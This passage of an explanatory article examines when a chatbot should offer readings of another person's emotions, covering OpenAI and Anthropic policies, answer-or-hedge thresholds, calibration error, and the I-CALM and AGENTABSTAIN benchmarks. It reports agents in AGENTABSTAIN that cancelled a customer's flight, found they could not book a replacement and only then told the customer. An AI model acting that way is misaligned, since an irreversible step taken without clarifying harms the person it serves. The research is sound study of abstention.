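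Both companies have other rules that apply to the employer's ranking even if loyalty doesn't count as an emotion. OpenAI bars customers from evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which seems to cover loyalty. Anthropic bars scoring people for trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent", so the employer could announce the ranking and claim to have complied. He would still have to follow Anthropic's rules for employment decisions. Under those rules, a qualified person must review any evaluation of a worker and be able to change it, and the worker must be told that AI produced it.

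Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy contains a general rule against inferring intentions. OpenAI prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their traits or on profiling, and Anthropic prohibits predictive policing. The policies would restrict a program that predicts from emails who is about to resign only if their rules on profiling, monitoring communications or employment covered it. Such a program also falls into a gap between two articles of the EU's AI Act.

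### When is a reading worth giving?

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking places no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't establish how sure a model has to be before it answers. That depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

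In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and silence earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth it when

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times c > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, so that *c* is 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake does three times as much harm, the model needs to be more than 75% sure, and if it does nine times as much, more than 90%.

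The choice of *c* depends on whose harm is counted. Suppose that a wrong verdict of "she's angry" does 1 point of harm to the man, who spends the evening worrying, and 2 points to the woman, because he picks a quarrel with her. If developers counted only harm to the user, they would set *c* at 1, and the chatbot would answer even if it was only 51% sure. If they also counted harm to the woman, *c* would be 3, and the chatbot would answer only when it was more than 75% sure. Developers who rely on users' ratings will tend to arrive at the lower value of *c*, since the woman doesn't rate the reply.

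The ranking also has a place for hedging, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *c* is 3, that a hedged right answer earns half a point, and that a hedged wrong answer costs half a point. The expected scores are then:

$$\text{flat} = p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3, \qquad \text{hedged} = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The hedged answer scores higher on average than silence once *p* is above 50%, and the flat answer scores higher than the hedged one only above about 83%. At 75%, where the simple rule would let the model start giving flat answers, a hedged answer earns a quarter of a point on average and a flat one earns nothing.

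A model can apply these thresholds to the invented figures from the earlier Bayes' rule example. A curt reply on an ordinary day had a 25% chance of coming from someone angry. That leaves a 75% chance that she isn't, so the best answer is the hedged "she's probably not angry". After a quarrel, the chance that she was angry rose to 75%, so "she's probably angry" would be right. "I'm furious with you" had a 92% chance of coming from someone angry, which is enough for a flat statement.

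Asking is also useful if the answer could change what the model says next. Suppose the model puts the chance that the woman is angry at 50%, so that neither a flat verdict nor a hedge would gain any points on average. It asks the man whether she usually texts like this. If he says no, the chance that she is angry rises to 80%, and if he says yes, it falls to 20%. Either way, the model can now give a hedged answer that is 80% likely to be right, which scores .3 points on average. The question is worth asking unless the demand on his time and patience outweighs that gain. Even a quick question would be a waste if both answers left the estimate at 50%.

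### Calibration, and why it is hard to check here

The rule works only if a model's confidence means something. A model is calibrated if its claims turn out right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 75 of every 100 readings it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Researchers often sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\big|$$

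Here *N* is the number of answers, and *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number in group *b*. Suppose a model gives 60 readings with 60% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 40 readings with 90% confidence, of which 28 are right. The first group is perfectly calibrated. In the second, 70% are right, a gap of 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is .4 × .2, or .08. This small error comes entirely from the readings that the model would state without hedging. With *c* at 3, those readings would average .7 − .9, or −.2 points each, so the model would have scored higher by saying nothing.

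Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 10% of messages come from angry people, a model that gives every message a 10% chance of anger is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one message from another. A useful model also has to assign higher probabilities to the messages that come from angry people.

Calculating any of this requires knowing which readings were right, and in the dinner case only the woman knows. If she hasn't decided what to do, even she can't confirm a claim about her plans. The man may tell the chatbot what happened next, but people probably report back more often after a disaster than after a pleasant evening. His report would also describe only how she seemed to him. And the reading can change the outcome, because a man who believes his partner is angry may write something defensive that makes her angry. The chatbot's reading would then look correct although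 it was wrong at first.

Developers could instead use labels from outside readers, which are cheap and plentiful, but a model's 80% confidence might then mean only that eight in ten readers would call the message angry. A model could also be perfectly calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some people, for example if it overestimates anger in one dialect and underestimates it in another.

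### Tests where somebody knows the answer

Research on when models should decline to answer mostly avoids this problem by using questions with checkable answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models about obscure facts and let them reply "I don't know". Whenever a model declined, the researchers then made it guess, which showed whether declining had prevented a mistake or withheld a right answer.

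I-CALM is a set of instructions that works without retraining the model. The model must report its confidence and is given five principles, one of which is not to make assumptions without evidence. It is also told that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. The points for "I don't know" raise the threshold for answering. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering is worth it only when *p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 0.4, which means *p* must be more than 70%.

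The table shows the results for OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini under three sets of instructions, scaled to 1,000 questions. The last column applies the simple rule above, with *c* set to 3 and a score of 0 for not answering.

| Instructions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 453 | 517 | 30 | −1,098 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 | 34 |
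| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | −236 |

Without encouragement to abstain, the model answered almost every question and was wrong more than half the time. Only the plain instruction to admit uncertainty scored better than answering nothing, but it also made the model withhold more than half of the right answers it could have given. With I-CALM, the model kept about 81% of its right answers and withheld about 64% of its mistakes. The last column puts I-CALM at a slight disadvantage, because its prompt set the penalty for a mistake at only 1 point. With that penalty, the two methods score almost the same.

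The plain instruction also has unpredictable effects. It made Llama-3-8B, an older open model, answer only two questions in a thousand. Averaged over three models, I-CALM was 28.7% better than the strongest alternative at separating likely mistakes from likely right answers when both methods answered equally often. For GPT-5 mini, though, keeping only the answers in which the model expressed most confidence worked slightly better. The promised reward for abstaining had the largest effect on when models abstained, and Zong and colleagues found that asking models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

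GPT-5 mini does not seem to have applied the 70% threshold accurately. If it had been calibrated and had answered only when more than 70% sure, at least 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64.5% were. Its calibration error over all questions was .10, which means its confidence was off by about ten percentage points on average. It was this far off even on questions of fact, and nothing suggests it would be better calibrated about a stranger's feelings.

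A second test, from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns actions. It has 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a booking system. In each pair, one task was safe, and the other was identical except for one change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or two records that contradicted each other. A model got credit for a pair only if it acted on the first task and either refused or asked for clarification on the second.

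Under this design, a model that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half right. Stronger models have come out since, but Liu and colleagues found that models' skill at carrying out tasks was only weakly related to whether they stopped when they should, so greater capability alone may not fix this.

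Voicing doubts while carrying out the risky action counted as a failure. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight, found that they couldn't book the replacement, and only then told the customer. An assistant with access to the man's phone could make the same mistake by sending his partner an apology and then asking him whether she had really been upset. A hedged reading is often the best reply in conversation, but the hedge comes too late if the assistant has already acted on the reading.

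### The measurement that is missing

Neither test involves a real person's state of mind. The first uses facts that can be checked in a reference work. The second includes ambiguous instructions, where a model has to notice that it can't tell what the user means, but a program generated them, and none of the eight kinds of trigger concerns what anyone feels. The studies of emotion described earlier do concern states of mind, but they don't reward a model for recognising that it can't tell. Li and colleagues compared models' labels with those of the people who wrote the posts, and found that models chose neutral far less often than the writers did, which is a sign of over-attribution. But they instructed the models to label every post, so a model could not reply that it needed to know more. In Strachan and colleagues' stories about faux pas, GPT-4 lost marks for saying that it couldn't tell.

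*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec. These tests can show whether a model hedged where OpenAI wanted it to, but not whether the person being described was angry.

The missing study would check a model's replies against the senders' own answers while leaving the model free to hedge, ask or decline. Researchers could recruit couples, friends and colleagues who agree to share some of their messages. Right after sending a message, the sender would privately record what they felt, what they wanted the recipient to understand and what they hoped would happen. The recipient would then ask a chatbot about the message in their own words, as the man did, and the researchers would compare the reply with the sender's record.

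Pairs like those in AGENTABSTAIN could keep a model from scoring well by always being vague. Each message could appear once on its own and once with a fact that settles the matter, such as a later text in which the sender writes "I was really hurt". The model would have to hold back in the first case and answer plainly in the second. Researchers could then report how often it attributed an emotion that the sender denied, how often its questions led to a better reply, and whether readings it called probable were right more often than those it called possible. They could also ask the recipients a day later what the chatbot had told them, to see whether they remembered the hedge.

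Such a study would have its own problems. People who know that researchers will see their messages may write more carefully, and couples in serious conflict are unlikely to volunteer. Senders can misjudge or misreport their feelings. The results would also come from people who had agreed to have their messages interpreted, unlike the woman in the dinner example.
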